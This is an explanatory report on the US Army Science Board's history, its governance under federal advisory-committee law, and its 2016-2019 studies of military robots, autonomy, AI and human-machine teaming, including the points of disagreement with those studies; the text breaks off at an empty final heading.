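# Army Science Board Studies of AI, Autonomy and Human-Machine Teaming

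## What the Army Science Board is and how it makes a study

The Army Science Board is the US Army's senior scientific advisory committee. It has at most 20 members, who serve without pay and advise the Army's civilian and military leaders on science, technology, equipment purchases and related matters. Its recommendations are not binding. Over the past decade the board has studied military robots, artificial intelligence (AI) and how soldiers and machines might share work. Some of the resulting reports are public, but for others the public has only a meeting notice or a short news item.

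The board's origins date to the Korean War. Early in 1951 a review of the Army's research programme recommended a standing group of scientific advisers, and that November Secretary of the Army Frank Pace took on ten scientists and industrialists without creating a formal committee. They included James Killian, the president of MIT, and William Shockley, the Bell Laboratories physicist who later shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor. In 1954 a House committee complained that the Army was not using the group effectively. Pace's successor, Robert Stevens, agreed, and planned a permanent charter and a larger membership. The 25-member Army Scientific Advisory Panel first met on 16 and 17 November 1954. By 1958 it had 70 members in eight subpanels.

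The present board replaced the panel in 1977 and was chartered under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), the 1972 law on committees of outsiders who advise the government. FACA requires these committees to announce their meetings and, with exceptions, open their records. Their charters lapse after two years unless the agency renews them. The U.S. Army's *Army Federal Advisory Committee Management Program* lists seven Army-sponsored committees, five of them required by law. The Science Board is one of the two discretionary committees, so the Pentagon can suspend it or let it lapse without asking Congress.

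### Who sits on the board

Under a 1988 Department of the Army regulation, the Secretary of the Army invited the board's members, choosing among civilians and federal employees from outside the Defense Department. By the time the Department of Defense (2024) renewed the board's charter in May 2024, the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense had the power to appoint members. They receive the board's advice through the Secretary of the Army.

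Under the 2024 rules, members serve terms of one to four years, subject to annual renewal, and normally serve no more than two terms in a row. They need special approval to sit on more than two of the department's advisory committees at once. The department looks for eminent people in science, technology, manufacturing, acquisition, logistics, business management and the natural and social sciences.

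The department has appointed members from a range of backgrounds. Inside Defense, a trade news service, reported the appointment of 20 new members whom Army Secretary Christine Wormuth had nominated and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had approved. Michael Williamson, a retired lieutenant general, became chair, and Katharina McFarland, a former assistant secretary of defense for acquisition, became vice chair. The others included Peter Chiarelli, once the Army's second-ranking general, and the defence analysts Andrew Krepinevich and Mackenzie Eaglen. A board of this kind knows a great deal about how the Army buys and fights, but it relies more on the specialists it consults to judge what a machine-learning system can do.

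Members from outside government join as special government employees, a category for experts who work for the government part-time. Federal ethics law generally bars them from official matters in which they have a financial stake. The department also expects them to give their own best judgement, represent no particular point of view and be free of conflicts of interest. They receive travel costs and a daily allowance.

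### From a question to a report

The Army Science Board's *Robotic and Autonomous Systems of Systems Architecture* (2017) is a good study to follow from start to finish because the board published the full report, which describes how the team worked.

A study starts from terms of reference, the memo in which the Army's leadership sets the questions. Here the Secretary of the Army asked the board to define the benefits of robotic and autonomous systems (RAS), the Army's term for uncrewed ground vehicles, uncrewed aircraft and the software that lets them act with less human control. He also asked which architecture would give the Army disruptive capabilities, and which approaches to collaboration between people and machines deserved more research. The commander of Training and Doctrine Command, which trains soldiers and develops the Army's ways of fighting, sponsored the work. Terms of reference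 leave a team some room, and this team concluded that it had to settle the more basic question of why the Army should want such systems at all before it could answer the Secretary properly. It later added the question of what was stopping the Army from fielding more capable ones.

The study team had experience in developing, buying and testing uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles, and in supporting fields such as communications, avionics and data analytics. Between January and July 2016, it consulted offices across the Army, Navy, Air Force, Joint Staff and Office of the Secretary of Defense about their research, acquisition programmes, operational experience and plans. It also drew on recent studies by companies, government agencies and other advisory boards, and the board put out a request for information in May. A team of part-time advisers can hardly run field trials in half a year,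 so its conclusions depend heavily on whom the members talked to and how hard they tested what they heard.

The whole Army Science Board meets in plenary session four times a year, according to a calendar it kept on its website. The autumn, winter and spring plenaries last about three days. The summer plenary, in Irvine, California, ran for 11 days in July 2023, and the board planned 12 for July 2024. That is long enough for teams to finish their findings together and present them to the other members. The robotics study fits this schedule, since its approved briefing, with findings and recommendations, is dated 28 July 2016.

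A study team's findings become the board's advice only after the full board has voted for them. The Department of Defense (2019) set a similar rule for the board's environmental subcommittee when it amended the charter. The subcommittee could not make decisions on the board's behalf, and its members could not report directly to the department or to any federal official. Everything had to go to the board for deliberation first.

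The text can change after the vote. The final robotics report came out in January 2017, almost six months after the approved briefing, and some of its definitions come from a White House report published in October 2016, after the approval. The findings and recommendations therefore carry the board's authority most clearly, while the surrounding explanation is the study team's work.

### What the public gets to see

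FACA requires meetings to be open by default, but the Pentagon can close all or part of a meeting on grounds listed in the Government in the Sunshine Act. For a military board, the most relevant grounds are classified defence information and companies' trade secrets. The department normally has to give 15 days' notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, but it can waive this requirement. It did so for a partly closed meeting on 30 January 2025. PolicyRisk's *Army skips notice for secret science board vote on combat readiness* (2025) reports that the notice came out on 3 February, after the meeting.

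Anyone may still send the board a written statement at any time, and the designated federal officer, the official who manages the committee for the government, must pass it to the members.

Whether to release a report to the public is a separate decision. Defense Department technical documents carry a distribution statement, a standard label for who may have a copy. The robotics report has statement A, which allows unlimited public release. Other labels restrict a document to government agencies, or to agencies and their contractors, and a classified report goes only to readers with the right clearance. FACA opens a committee's records to the public unless they are exempt under freedom-of-information law, and the exemptions will often cover the records of a board that writes about weapons and their weaknesses.

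A published report is not Army policy. The board states at the front of the robotics report that the opinions and recommendations are those of the study members and do not necessarily reflect the official position of the Army or the Defense Department. The report's claim that a lack of advocacy among Army leaders slowed the adoption of robots is therefore the advisers' judgement, not an admission by the Army.

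### The suspension of 2021 and the dismissals of 2025

Because the Secretary of Defense appoints the members, he can also send them home. Two secretaries have done so.

In January 2021, days after taking office as Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin ordered a "zero-based review" in which each of the department's advisory committees had to justify its existence. His memo, *DoD Advisory Committees*, listed the US Army Science Board among them. The board's members had to end their service by 16 February 2021, and the Secretary of the Army, as its sponsor, had until 30 April to submit a business case for keeping it. All committee operations stopped at once unless Austin or his deputy directed otherwise, and nobody could do committee work without a valid appointment. The order made no general exception for studies already under way, so any that the board had open that February lost both their authorization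 to continue and the members working on them.

The suspension lasted about seven months. According to MeriTalk's *Defense Sec. Austin Restarts 16 DoD Advisory Boards*, it ended on 2 September 2021, when the Pentagon's press secretary, John Kirby, announced that 16 committees could resume work. GovCon Wire's *Secretary Lloyd Austin OKs 16 DOD Advisory Committees to Restart Operations* lists the Army Science Board first. Clearance did not restore the old members. Austin had reserved all appointments for himself and his deputy, and sponsors had to develop their lists of candidates in consultation with the Pentagon's White House liaison. The board was meeting again by early 2023 at the latest, since its calendar shows a winter plenary in Orlando from 31 January to 2 February of that year. The review also changed how studies begin, because Austin required written terms of reference for all committee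 work unless a statute or presidential directive provided otherwise.

The second, more extensive interruption began in March 2025, when the chief of staff to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth opened a 45-day review and froze the operations and spending of the department's advisory committees, except for those whose members the president or Congress appoints. Sponsors had to report, among other things, what each committee cost, which of its recommendations had been carried out, and whether to keep, merge or end it. On 23 April Hegseth dismissed the members. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025), gave sponsors two days to notify them and 30 days to propose replacements. The Deputy Secretary could keep individuals whose work was needed for national security.

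Hegseth's order does not name the Army Science Board, but its terms cover the board. Maher (2025) reported in *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members* that the order applied to every advisory body whose members neither the president nor Congress appoints. The Secretary of Defense appointed the Science Board's members. Bertuca (2025) wrote in *Defense Policy Board renewed* that the April memo had dismissed the department's other advisory bodies along with the policy board. The order allowed exceptions for individuals, and the Pentagon did not answer Maher's questions about who had stayed, so a few members may have kept their seats.

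The board itself survived the review. In September 2025 Hegseth let committees resume and told sponsors to check each charter against the president's and the department's priorities. The reviewers had recommended terminating 14 committees, but only two closed, according to Military Times' *In reversal, Pentagon keeps women's advisory group, adds four more* (2025), and the Army Science Board was not one of the two.

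### The renewal of 2026 and the merger next door

On 8 May 2026 the Department of Defense (2026) announced in the Federal Register (91 FR 25346) that it was renewing the board as a discretionary committee, with Ellen Holthoff as its designated federal officer. The notice uses the name Department of War, which the department adopted in September 2025. Govly's *Renewal of U.S. Army Science Board Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), a contracting service's summary of the notice, describes the board's purpose as giving the Army independent advice on science, technology and innovation, with a focus on rapid innovation, acquisition reform and emerging technologies. It lists an estimated annual budget of $3,300,624 and a maximum of 20 members, the same limit as before. The subcommittees include one for digital technologies and military communications and one for weapons systems.

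The renewed charter permits the board to work, but the Army does not appear to have announced new members or a new study since the dismissals. The Air Force has moved faster with its equivalent committee, naming 14 members in July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members*).

Early in 2026 the Pentagon merged two department-wide committees, the long-standing Defense Science Board, which advised on military research, and the younger Defense Innovation Board, which had close ties to the technology industry. The Department of War (2026) gave notice of the new Science, Technology, and Innovation Board in February. The Science, Technology and Innovation Board presents the merger as a cure for the "more siloed efforts" of its predecessors. Under the Department of War's *Charter Science, Technology, and Innovation Board* (2026), its members are unpaid special government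 employees, much like the Army's advisers.

The merged Science, Technology and Innovation Board soon had work and members. Its *Current Efforts* includes a study, ordered by Congress, of whether the missile test site and garrison at Kwajalein Atoll should join the department's group of major test ranges. *DOW Names New Science, Technology & Innovation Board Members* (Edwards, 2026) reported the board's new members in May. The Army Science Board has kept its separate identity but has shown less activity so far.

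### The board's vocabulary

The Army Science Board had long drawn on the work of the Defense Science Board. Because the field already had many definitions, the Army board wrote no new ones for its 2017 robotics report. It took most of the report's definitions from the Defense Science Board's June 2016 study of autonomy and the White House's October 2016 report on AI.

*Autonomy*, in the Army Science Board's usage, is "the level of independence that humans grant a system" to carry out a task within set bounds. The system senses its surroundings, builds its own picture of the situation, and uses it to plan and decide. People set the limits, and can widen or narrow them to suit the mission, the risk and the way they work with the machine. They delegate *cognitive functions*, each of which is one piece of analysis, planning or decision within a larger task. For example, a commander might let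 a vehicle plan its own route while an operator still chooses the targets. *Dynamic autonomy* means that people can change this allocation during the mission as conditions change. The board therefore rejected fixed levels of autonomy in favour of a continuous range, and insisted that autonomy is never unbounded or unsupervised. That claim is partly a definition and partly a promise about how the Army will use the machines, since an engineer could build a system that operates without bounds or supervision.

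*Artificial intelligence* is the ability of a computer system to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising speech or interpreting images. It overlaps with autonomy but is not the same thing. An aircraft that flies home when it loses its radio link has a little autonomy, but it needs only an if-then rule to do this. A program that sorts photographs for an analyst may use advanced AI and have hardly any autonomy.

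The board distinguished two ways of building AI. In an *expert system*, programmers turn human knowledge into explicit rules, and the same inputs generally give the same result. In *machine learning*, the computer learns a task from large amounts of data. The board described learning systems as typically non-deterministic, because they keep learning as they work and may respond differently to the same input. This description is too general, because developers often freeze a trained model before deploying it, and a frozen model can give the same result every time for the same input. A frozen model is still hard to test because nobody wrote the rules that produce its behaviour, so testers cannot simply read them.

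The board did not define *human-machine teaming* separately. Its definition of autonomy includes the phrase as one of the things to which people should fit a machine's independence. Instead of a separate definition, the board offered a scale of collaboration. At the low end, the operator uses the machine strictly as a tool. At the high end, the two are equal partners that share goals and an understanding of the situation but otherwise act independently. The board put the Army's robots of 2016 near the low end. In broader use, human-machine teaming means that soldiers and machines share a task, dividing the work in a way that designers fix in advance or the team adjusts as it goes. The older Army term *manned-unmanned teaming* refers more narrowly to crewed vehicles or aircraft working with uncrewed ones.

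The last two terms describe how closely a person supervises a machine. The board used "man-in-the-loop" for extremely tight supervision and "man-on-the-loop" for very loose supervision, with many degrees between them. Most people who use the terms distinguish them more sharply. To them, a human *in the loop* makes the decision, like the Predator drone operator in the board's example who has eyes on the target and releases a weapon, while a human *on the loop* monitors the machine and can intervene. The board's definition leaves open whether the supervisor could intervene soon enough to matter, but the sharper one raises that question. The board argued that a useful response in electronic warfare takes nanoseconds, far too fast for a human in the loop. A person on the loop could not stop a single response at that speed either, and could only switch the function off or narrow its limits before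 the next one.

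## The 2016 robotics study and its two worked designs

Acting Army Secretary Eric Fanning ordered the robotics study in a memo dated 4 January 2016, according to Inside Defense's *ASB terms of reference for robotic systems-of-systems architecture study* (2016). It was one of six studies he commissioned that month. Inside Defense described the effort as a collective search for ideas that would give the future Army a disruptive advantage over its adversaries.

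The Department of the Army's *Army Science Board Request for Information on Robotic and Autonomous Systems-of-Systems* (2016), issued to companies that May, sets out Fanning's questions in more detail. The team was to identify the Army formations that could gain the most from RAS in the next 7 to 10 years and over 10 to 25 years. For each application, it was to consider cost, manpower, survivability and effectiveness, using existing vehicles and aircraft where it could. The team already had seven concepts, including a weapon against enemy armour, a platoon of crewed and uncrewed armoured vehicles, and delivery of supplies straight to the units that need them. Companies had four pages to describe a product, its autonomy and how it worked with people. The Department of the Army moved the deadline from 27 May to 14 June, about six weeks before the board's vote. The final report does not discuss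 the replies.

The usual case for military robots is that they take over dull, dirty and dangerous work. The team accepted this, but found it too general to show Fanning what a particular formation would gain. The benefit depends on the enemy, the mission and the phase of the conflict, and nobody could work through every combination. The team therefore tried to answer its own question, "why RAS?", with concrete examples.

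The study began with brief sketches for each of the six warfighting functions, the Army's standard list of what a force does in battle. For intelligence, software could pick out the drone footage that an analyst should watch. For mission command, small aircraft could relay radio messages between scattered units. Armed ground vehicles could support movement and manoeuvre, and networked air and ground robots could add to the Army's artillery fires. For protection, the team wanted bomb-disposal robots that let soldiers stand further away. For sustainment, it wanted driverless trucks that follow a crewed lead vehicle.

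The members based these sketches on their own expertise and on what they heard from others. For a firmer answer, the team chose one ground vehicle and one aircraft and developed each into a point design, a single design with numbers, picked from many possible ones. It then imagined each machine in a short battle scenario against an enemy with forces comparable to America's. From the two designs, the team concluded that an uncrewed machine can be smaller, lighter and cheaper for the same effect, and that commanders can use it in ways they would not use a crewed one because they can accept losing it.

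### The ground vehicle

The team started from the weaknesses of the M1A2 Abrams, the Army's main battle tank. It weighs nearly 80 tons, so a C-17 transport aircraft can carry only one, and many bridges cannot support it. The Army had also cut its armoured brigades. The team warned that in a large war, infantry brigades and brigades built around the Stryker, a lighter wheeled vehicle, would have to fight enemy tanks and suffer heavy casualties. It wanted to give a Stryker brigade a tank's firepower without slowing the brigade down.

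Much of a tank's weight comes from the need to carry and protect a crew. The crew needs room, which makes the vehicle bigger, and a bigger vehicle needs more armour. The Army will not compromise the crew's safety, so designers cannot save weight by thinning the armour. The crew also needs a tolerable ride, shelter from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and a gun whose blast pressure will not injure it. Without a crew, these requirements disappear. The turret can shrink, which makes the vehicle about a third smaller as a target, and designers can decide how much armour is worth its weight. The lighter vehicle also burns less fuel and puts less wear on its drive train.

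Engineers at TARDEC, the Army's research centre for tanks and other ground vehicles, turned this reasoning into a design for the team.

| Property | Vehicle to match | Point design |
|---|---|---|
| Firepower | M1A2 Abrams tank | 120 mm XM360 gun with 36 rounds, plus a remotely operated .50-calibre weapon |
| Survivability | Bradley armoured vehicle | Protection against medium cannon, rocket-propelled grenades and explosively formed penetrators (metal slugs shaped and fired by an explosive charge) |
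| Deployability | Stryker armoured vehicle | 25-ton class |
| Cost | None given | About $2 million to $3 million each |

Two of these vehicles would work with two Strykers. A pair of soldiers in each Stryker would drive a robot and aim its gun by remote control, watching its video through virtual-reality headsets. The robots would go ahead while the Strykers stayed back. If one robot came under fire, the other could swing its gun towards the source automatically, but a soldier would still pull the trigger.

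A weight saving is credible. The same engineering centre sketched two crewed vehicles for the Army Science Board's 2019 armour study, *An Independent Assessment of the Next Generation Armor/Anti-Armor Strategy*. The version for three soldiers weighed roughly 50 to 55 tons and the version for two roughly 40 to 45. The figure of 25 tons is less certain, because designs tend to gain weight in development. The armour study recounts how the crewed vehicles of the Future Combat Systems, a programme the Army cancelled in 2009, grew from 20 tons to 35 as engineers added protection.

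The vehicle has a tank's gun, but its armour, which stops medium cannon fire, would not stop a shell from the enemy tanks it is meant to fight. The team argued that modern weapons threaten even the heaviest armour, so a small, quick and cheap vehicle may be the better choice. It thought losses might even be lower than with crewed tanks, but offered no calculation.

The radio link is a more serious weakness. The team criticised the Army's existing robots for needing a dedicated high-bandwidth link that an enemy could jam or hack, but the first version of its own vehicle would need one too. An enemy as capable as the one in the team's scenario would surely attack that link. The team also acknowledged that a commander who loses contact with a robot may not know its condition, whereas a crew can assess the damage and improvise.

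The manpower saving, one of the measures Fanning had asked for, is also unclear. Two operators would replace an Abrams crew of four, but someone must drive the Stryker too, and the team did not say who. The team allowed for a third operator, a tank commander, if experiments showed the need.

Outsiders cannot compare this design with the alternatives, for which the team referred readers to the board's companion study of armour and anti-armour weapons. The meeting notice in the Federal Register (2016) lists that study as classified. The robotics study also had a classified part, which the board heard in closed session.

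### The aircraft

The other point design is a small aircraft that would loiter for several hours and help Army helicopters get past an enemy's air defences. Soldiers could change its payload in the field, fitting sensors for one mission and jamming equipment or a radio relay for the next. The Army would treat it as *attritable*, meaning cheap enough to lose.

The team estimated the aircraft's size from its payload by comparing payload with total weight for existing uncrewed aircraft of similar endurance. It concluded that a 20-pound payload needs an aircraft of about 70 pounds, and a 30-pound payload one of about 100. Several aircraft of that size already existed, so this estimate has better support than the weight of the robotic tank. The price has less support, since the team called $100,000 per aircraft a "stretch" goal and made it depend on large production runs.

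### Testing the designs

A point design can show that a gun, an engine and some armour fit within a weight limit and that no part requires a new invention, but not how often the vehicle would hit its target, how it would cope with mud and jamming, or whether tired soldiers could operate it. The team overstated its evidence when it wrote that its evaluation had "confirmed" that RAS can help to solve major warfighting problems. Elsewhere it was more careful and asked for experiments to establish the operational value.

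The study proposed a campaign of learning, a linked series of simulations, prototypes, experiments and field assessments. For the ground vehicle, soldiers would first try out the tactics and the radio link on substitute vehicles. Engineers would then mount the proposed gun on an existing chassis, such as a Bradley's, before building a complete prototype. The final trials would pit the purpose-built machines against a live opposing force. The team also wanted a firm cost target and "a willingness to fail, learn, and improve".

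Computer models could not have replaced these trials. In its 2019 armour study, the Army Science Board used Army combat simulations to compare its crewed concepts with Russian tanks, and the ratio of enemy to American losses was about ten times better than with current vehicles. But the Board found that the Army's models could barely represent uncrewed systems fighting alongside crewed forces, and it left robots to a later phase of the study. The public robotics report contains no such calculation for either of its designs. The armour study also concluded that a combat vehicle of about 20 tons, light enough for rapid deployment by air, could not counter the tank formations of an equal enemy. The Board based this conclusion on the history of crewed vehicles, so it does not refute the case for a 25-ton robot, but it does mean that case needs stronger evidence.

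### How soldiers and machines would divide the work

In both designs, the machines start with little independence and gain more over time. Soldiers would first steer the ground vehicle by remote control and later supervise it as it navigated on its own. The team wanted dynamic autonomy, which would require software that let people move tasks between operator and machine or between levels of command.

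The team expected new abilities to arrive one feature at a time and called this "creeping autonomy". Its example was a car whose cruise control improves with each software update until the car drives itself. A tank might similarly take over driving, then evasive manoeuvres, then pointing its gun at likely threats. This is a realistic account of how software spreads, but the team did not discuss the risk that each step may look too small to need a fresh decision about how much control people should give up, even though the steps together amount to a large change.

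The team wanted robots to begin under strict restrictions. The Army would first use advanced AI in electronic warfare and data processing, where a mistake is less likely to hurt anyone, and leave functions that endanger people until last. Soldiers would always be either in the loop or on it. For weapons, the team assumed "meaningful human control", citing the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons. It also wrote as though department policy required a human in the loop for every robotic weapon, but the passage it quoted from the directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each shot.

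Fanning had also asked which approaches to collaboration deserved more research. The team described two existing programmes. In Squad X, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA was using air and ground robots to help the members of an infantry squad keep track of one another. An Army Research Laboratory alliance was working on robots that understand the stages of a mission, move tactically without relying on GPS, and tell soldiers about important events without waiting to be asked. The team argued that a true partner would also have to disclose its condition, its picture of the battlefield and the reasons for its decisions. This makes communications harder, because partners who share a picture of a fast-moving battle may need to talk almost continuously, while a robot that works alone can stay nearly silent. The team noted both trends and asked for radio links that resist jamming and are hard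 to detect. But it did not ask for research on collaboration as such in either of its formal recommendations, which makes this its least substantial answer to the Secretary.

### Separating decisions from driving

A new military vehicle often reaches the troops 10 to 15 years after its designers have settled on its technology, and by then its electronics can be obsolete. The software is also hard to update, because the main contractor usually writes all of it, keeps some of the code proprietary and ties it closely to the behaviour of that one vehicle. Every improvement then means paying the same contractor to rewrite and retest the code.

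The team wanted to separate two kinds of software. Control software keeps the machine stable and carries out steering commands, so it must react almost instantly and suit the vehicle's weight and mechanics. Decision software recognises objects, plans routes or coordinates several machines, and much of it could run on any vehicle. A layer called *middleware* would connect decision software to the machine through standard interfaces. Middleware adds a short delay, which hardly matters for planning a route but could matter for keeping a robot balanced. Control software could therefore remain closed, with its own fast connection. The Army could buy decision software from whoever wrote the best version and install it without involving the vehicle's maker.

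That would weaken the contractor's hold on upgrades, but they would still need testing. A new route planner, for example, has to be tested with the vehicle's control software because it may take the vehicle into situations that software has never handled. The arrangement also depends on common standards. Several groups were writing them at the time, and the team urged the services to settle on a single set.

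### Trust and testing

The team found that distrust took different forms. Policymakers worried about "killer robots". Senior defence and Army leaders suspected that brochures and slide presentations grossly exaggerated what the machines could do. Soldiers wanted to know that a robot would behave predictably and not harm their own side. The team pointed out to policymakers that people can supervise and constrain any autonomous system. It offered experiments to the leaders, and it offered soldiers clearer displays and a part in the testing.

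No test programme can cover every combination of terrain, enemy action and mechanical failure, especially for a machine that adapts. The team proposed adapting the method used to flight-test new combat aircraft. Engineers first build a detailed simulation, which teaches the test pilots what to expect. The first real flights are straight and level. Engineers compare the results with the simulation, correct both the aircraft and the simulation, and then permit slightly harder flights. Once the simulation's predictions hold under a set of stressful conditions, engineers use it to predict how the aircraft will behave in conditions they have not flown. The team suggested "clearing the trust envelope" of a robot in the same way, allowing it more functions as people come to understand its behaviour.

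The comparison is weaker for machine learning. Engineers understand the physics of flight well, so an aircraft seldom surprises them between tested conditions. A learning system may react quite differently to two scenes that look alike to a person, and an enemy will search for such scenes. Starting small and expanding slowly is still a sensible way to limit the harm from early mistakes, but a successful simulation would justify less confidence in a robot than in an aircraft. The team presented the method as an idea to explore.

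### Why the Army held back

The team thought both designs could enter service fairly soon using mature technology. But the Army had few plans for new robotic programs of record, which are acquisition programs with their own approved requirement and budget line. The team blamed this on a lack of advocacy among Army leaders, which it traced to three causes.

The first cause was scattered authority over robots. The Army's centres of excellence, each focused on a warfighting function, had not actively embraced the technology, and no official argued for it when the Army allocated funds. The Navy had recently created a deputy assistant secretary for unmanned systems. The team suggested basing an operational advocate at the Army Capabilities Integration Center, which worked on future needs, but did not insist that the Army copy the Navy's post. The second cause was the budget, which was unlikely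 to grow, so a new robot would have to take money from an existing programme with defenders of its own. The third was a lack of trust.

This diagnosis is plausible, but the body of the report has no spending figures to support it. A shortage of advocates could also mean that leaders had examined the available robots and found other equipment more urgent.

The team was ambivalent about whether the leaders' distrust was a fault. It listed lack of trust beside organisational resistance as an obstacle, and wrote that leaders "must be convinced" that robots can deliver. But its own account implies that their caution was reasonable. It conceded that the doubts came from experience, since the Army's existing robots needed so many operators and maintainers that the word "unmanned" seemed "a misnomer". Its remedy was to collect the missing evidence, which would make little sense if the leaders were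 merely stubborn.

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), on which the Army's advisers drew, put more of the burden of establishing trust on the machine. It said that designers must make a system trustworthy for its mission and that people must be able to tell whether a system in use is working within its competence. The campaign of learning partly follows this view, since its simulations would help calibrate trust, which could mean lowering it. But the team also made building trust an objective of the campaign and named no result that would lead the Army to drop either design.

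The full board adopted the findings and two recommendations unanimously. Each recommendation is addressed to a particular official:

- The Chief of Staff of the Army, its most senior general, should issue an order with four parts. It would start the campaign of learning, begin advanced design work on the counter-armour vehicle and the loitering aircraft, and name a central advocate for RAS. It would also set up a committee of the Army Requirements Oversight Council to turn the results into requirements for new equipment.
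- The Assistant Secretary of the Army for Acquisition, Logistics and Technology should work with the other services to define the open software architecture. The same official should develop a detailed simulation toolset for designing and testing robots, training their operators and judging how far to trust them.

Neither recommendation included a budget or a deadline, although the team had named competition for money as one of the main obstacles. In its 2019 armour study, by contrast, the Army Science Board proposed developing the crewed tank replacement over six to eight years at a cost of $2 billion to $3 billion.

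## Studies of teaming, artificial intelligence and command

The robotics study described two specific machines, including their weights, guns and prices. The board's next large studies examined a whole way of fighting and relied mainly on visits, briefings and the members' own judgement. In February 2017 the Secretary of the Army asked the board to examine *multi-domain battle*, the Army's emerging concept for combining action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. A request for a follow-up came in October. While the board worked on it, the Army renamed the concept *multi-domain operations* because it wanted to include the rivalry before and after a war. Both study teams gave robots and AI a large part in the concept, though neither study was mainly about them.

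Both final reports are public. The Army Science Board heard the 2017 study as a classified report in closed session in July 2017, according to Inside Defense. The public version, *Multi-Domain Battle* (2018), followed in January. Its successor, *Multi Domain Operations* (2019), reprints the 2017 summary and has a classified annex on Russia and China.

### A battlefield full of robots

General Stephen Townsend, who headed Training and Doctrine Command, described the underlying problem in 2018. American forces coordinated across domains only occasionally, even against Islamic State, which could not contest any domain. Against an enemy of similar strength to their own, they would have to coordinate continuously while under attack in every domain at once.

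The 2017 team made more than 30 visits and concentrated on technology for armed conflict. It started from the *kill chain*, the six steps by which a force finds a target, fixes its position, tracks it, chooses a weapon, attacks and assesses the result. Traditionally all six steps take place in one domain, and sometimes on one aircraft or ship. The team proposed a "kill matrix" that would give the commander several options at many of the steps and give the enemy more to worry about. If an enemy shot down the aircraft tracking a target, for example, a satellite or a ground robot might take over.

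To supply those alternatives, the team imagined large numbers of "bots" spread across the battlefield. Some would gather intelligence or relay messages, and others would carry weapons, deceive the enemy or deliver supplies. They would begin under supervised autonomy, acting on their own while people monitored them. As trust grew, people would grant them more independence, and their numbers would rise by factors of 10, 100 and eventually 1,000. The team gave no dates for these increases.

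The figures show how much the plan depends on autonomy. The robotics study's ground vehicle required two operators, and no brigade could find that many for each robot if the number of robots grew a thousandfold. Most of the machines would have to operate with very little human attention. The team also expected communications to fail in a major war, so supervision would be weakest during the heaviest fighting. At times the only working links might be intermittent and low-bandwidth, able to carry little more than the commander's general intent, and a local commander would fight on with machines cheap enough to lose.

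The 2017 team's findings about the Army's preparations are better supported than its picture of the future. The Army was using manned-unmanned teaming mainly for logistics, bomb disposal and reconnaissance, and the team saw room to extend it. The team found little in-depth analysis of multi-domain battle, and the case for the concept was so far only qualitative. It also found too few exercises in which the enemy jammed radios and GPS, attacked networks or made serious use of drones. Advisers can identify such gaps fairly reliably by asking the people who would have done the work and reading what they produced.

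The team also judged that the Army was too cautious about how soon robots and automation would be available, a forecast that rests on the members' reading of the technology. It mainly recommended another campaign of learning, with experiments under degraded communications and electronic attack. It noted that the board's studies had "consistently recommended more experimentation", which suggests that the earlier recommendations had not produced enough of it.

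### People who help the machine

The 2018 team had eight members, including its leader, Ron Sega, a retired Air Force major general, and Tony Tether, a former director of DARPA. Two other advisers served as a red team to challenge the team's reasoning. The Acting Secretary had set four questions. Three were about how the Army should work with the other services, civilian agencies and allies before, during and after a war with a major power, and the fourth was about what technology was missing. The team made more than 60 visits. The board approved the findings on 18 July 2018, but the report did not appear until May 2019.

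One of the ten sets of findings concerns "optimized human-machine systems". The team concluded that multi-domain operations could not be effective without them. It argued that sensors in all five domains produce more data than people can sort in time without machine learning, and that the speed a force needs to recognise a target, tell it apart from other objects and decide what to do is "moving beyond human capacity".

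It described several ways to divide the work. A machine may improve a person's decisions, for instance by sifting sensor data. In a complex scene, a person may improve the machine's decisions. A machine may also extend a person's reach by carrying a camera, a weapon or supplies to a distant place. The best combination would vary with the situation and change as the technology improved.

The team then floated the more radical idea that it might be preferable to involve a person only when the machine needs help, whereas engineers usually build the computer to help the person. This goes further than putting a human on the loop, since nobody would need to watch the machine between requests. The machine would have to detect its own difficulties and signal for help, but a learning system can be wrong without any indication of uncertainty, and would then send no signal. The person called on might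 also need time to understand a situation they had not been following. The team did not discuss either problem, and its formal recommendation does not include the idea.

The team expected supervised autonomy in the near term, both because of ethical concern for keeping a person in the loop and because it believed full autonomy was unlikely to work in contested environments. It cited an article in *Army Magazine* for this view. The second reason needs more support, since enemy jamming is also a common argument for greater autonomy. A robot that has lost its link must act alone, stop or go home. The 2017 team's description of failing communications also supports that argument.

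The argument from speed is also less settled than the findings suggest, because it depends partly on how fast the enemy can act. The board paid the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US government, for four papers on Russia, one of them about military AI. The Center's analysts judged that Russia lagged behind the United States and China. They expected its forces to use AI for the foreseeable future to help existing systems and their operators with decisions and awareness. That is a more modest threat than an enemy whose machines outpace human thought, although the classified material on China may have been more alarming. Some tasks, such as intercepting missiles, clearly need machine speed whatever the enemy's progress in AI, but in others a slower and more accurate decision may be better. The team acknowledged that the Army had to understand the trade-off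 between speed and accuracy, but did not estimate it for any task.

Like the robotics team, the 2018 team wanted people to build trust in the machines gradually, by practising with them in realistic settings of increasing difficulty. It also expected teaming to change whom the Army recruits. Soldiers who work closely with machines may need a talent for highly complex thinking, and in some specialties they may not have to meet the traditional physical standards.

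The team recommended that the Army's acquisition chief and Army Futures Command, the new headquarters for modernisation, "develop and field" optimised systems, including trusted autonomy, AI and machine learning in operations, planning, wargaming, experimentation, acquisition and business processes. The list covers so much of the Army's work that almost any AI project would count as progress. The team also never specified which measure the Army should optimise, and engineers cannot look for the best combination without one. The pairing that makes decisions fastest may not be the one that makes the fewest mistakes or loses the fewest soldiers.

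Two other recommendations were easier to act on. One was for Army Futures Command to build a "Three Block War" laboratory, named after the idea that troops may have to fight, keep the peace and deliver aid within three neighbouring city blocks. Researchers would use it to explore new technology for urban fighting and to test drones for attack and defence. The other was for the command to develop counter-drone defences that would cost less than the attacks they stopped.

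The team's evidence for the drone threat was mixed. It cited reports of armed drones in the Middle East and Ukraine, but its example of a large formation was a light show by 1,200 Intel drones at the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. It suggested that formations ten times as large could exist within a year. Such a show demonstrates that one operator can launch and coordinate many cheap aircraft, but it is poor evidence of how a swarm would fight, because the aircraft follow a planned routine and nobody tries to jam them.

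### What 60 visits can establish

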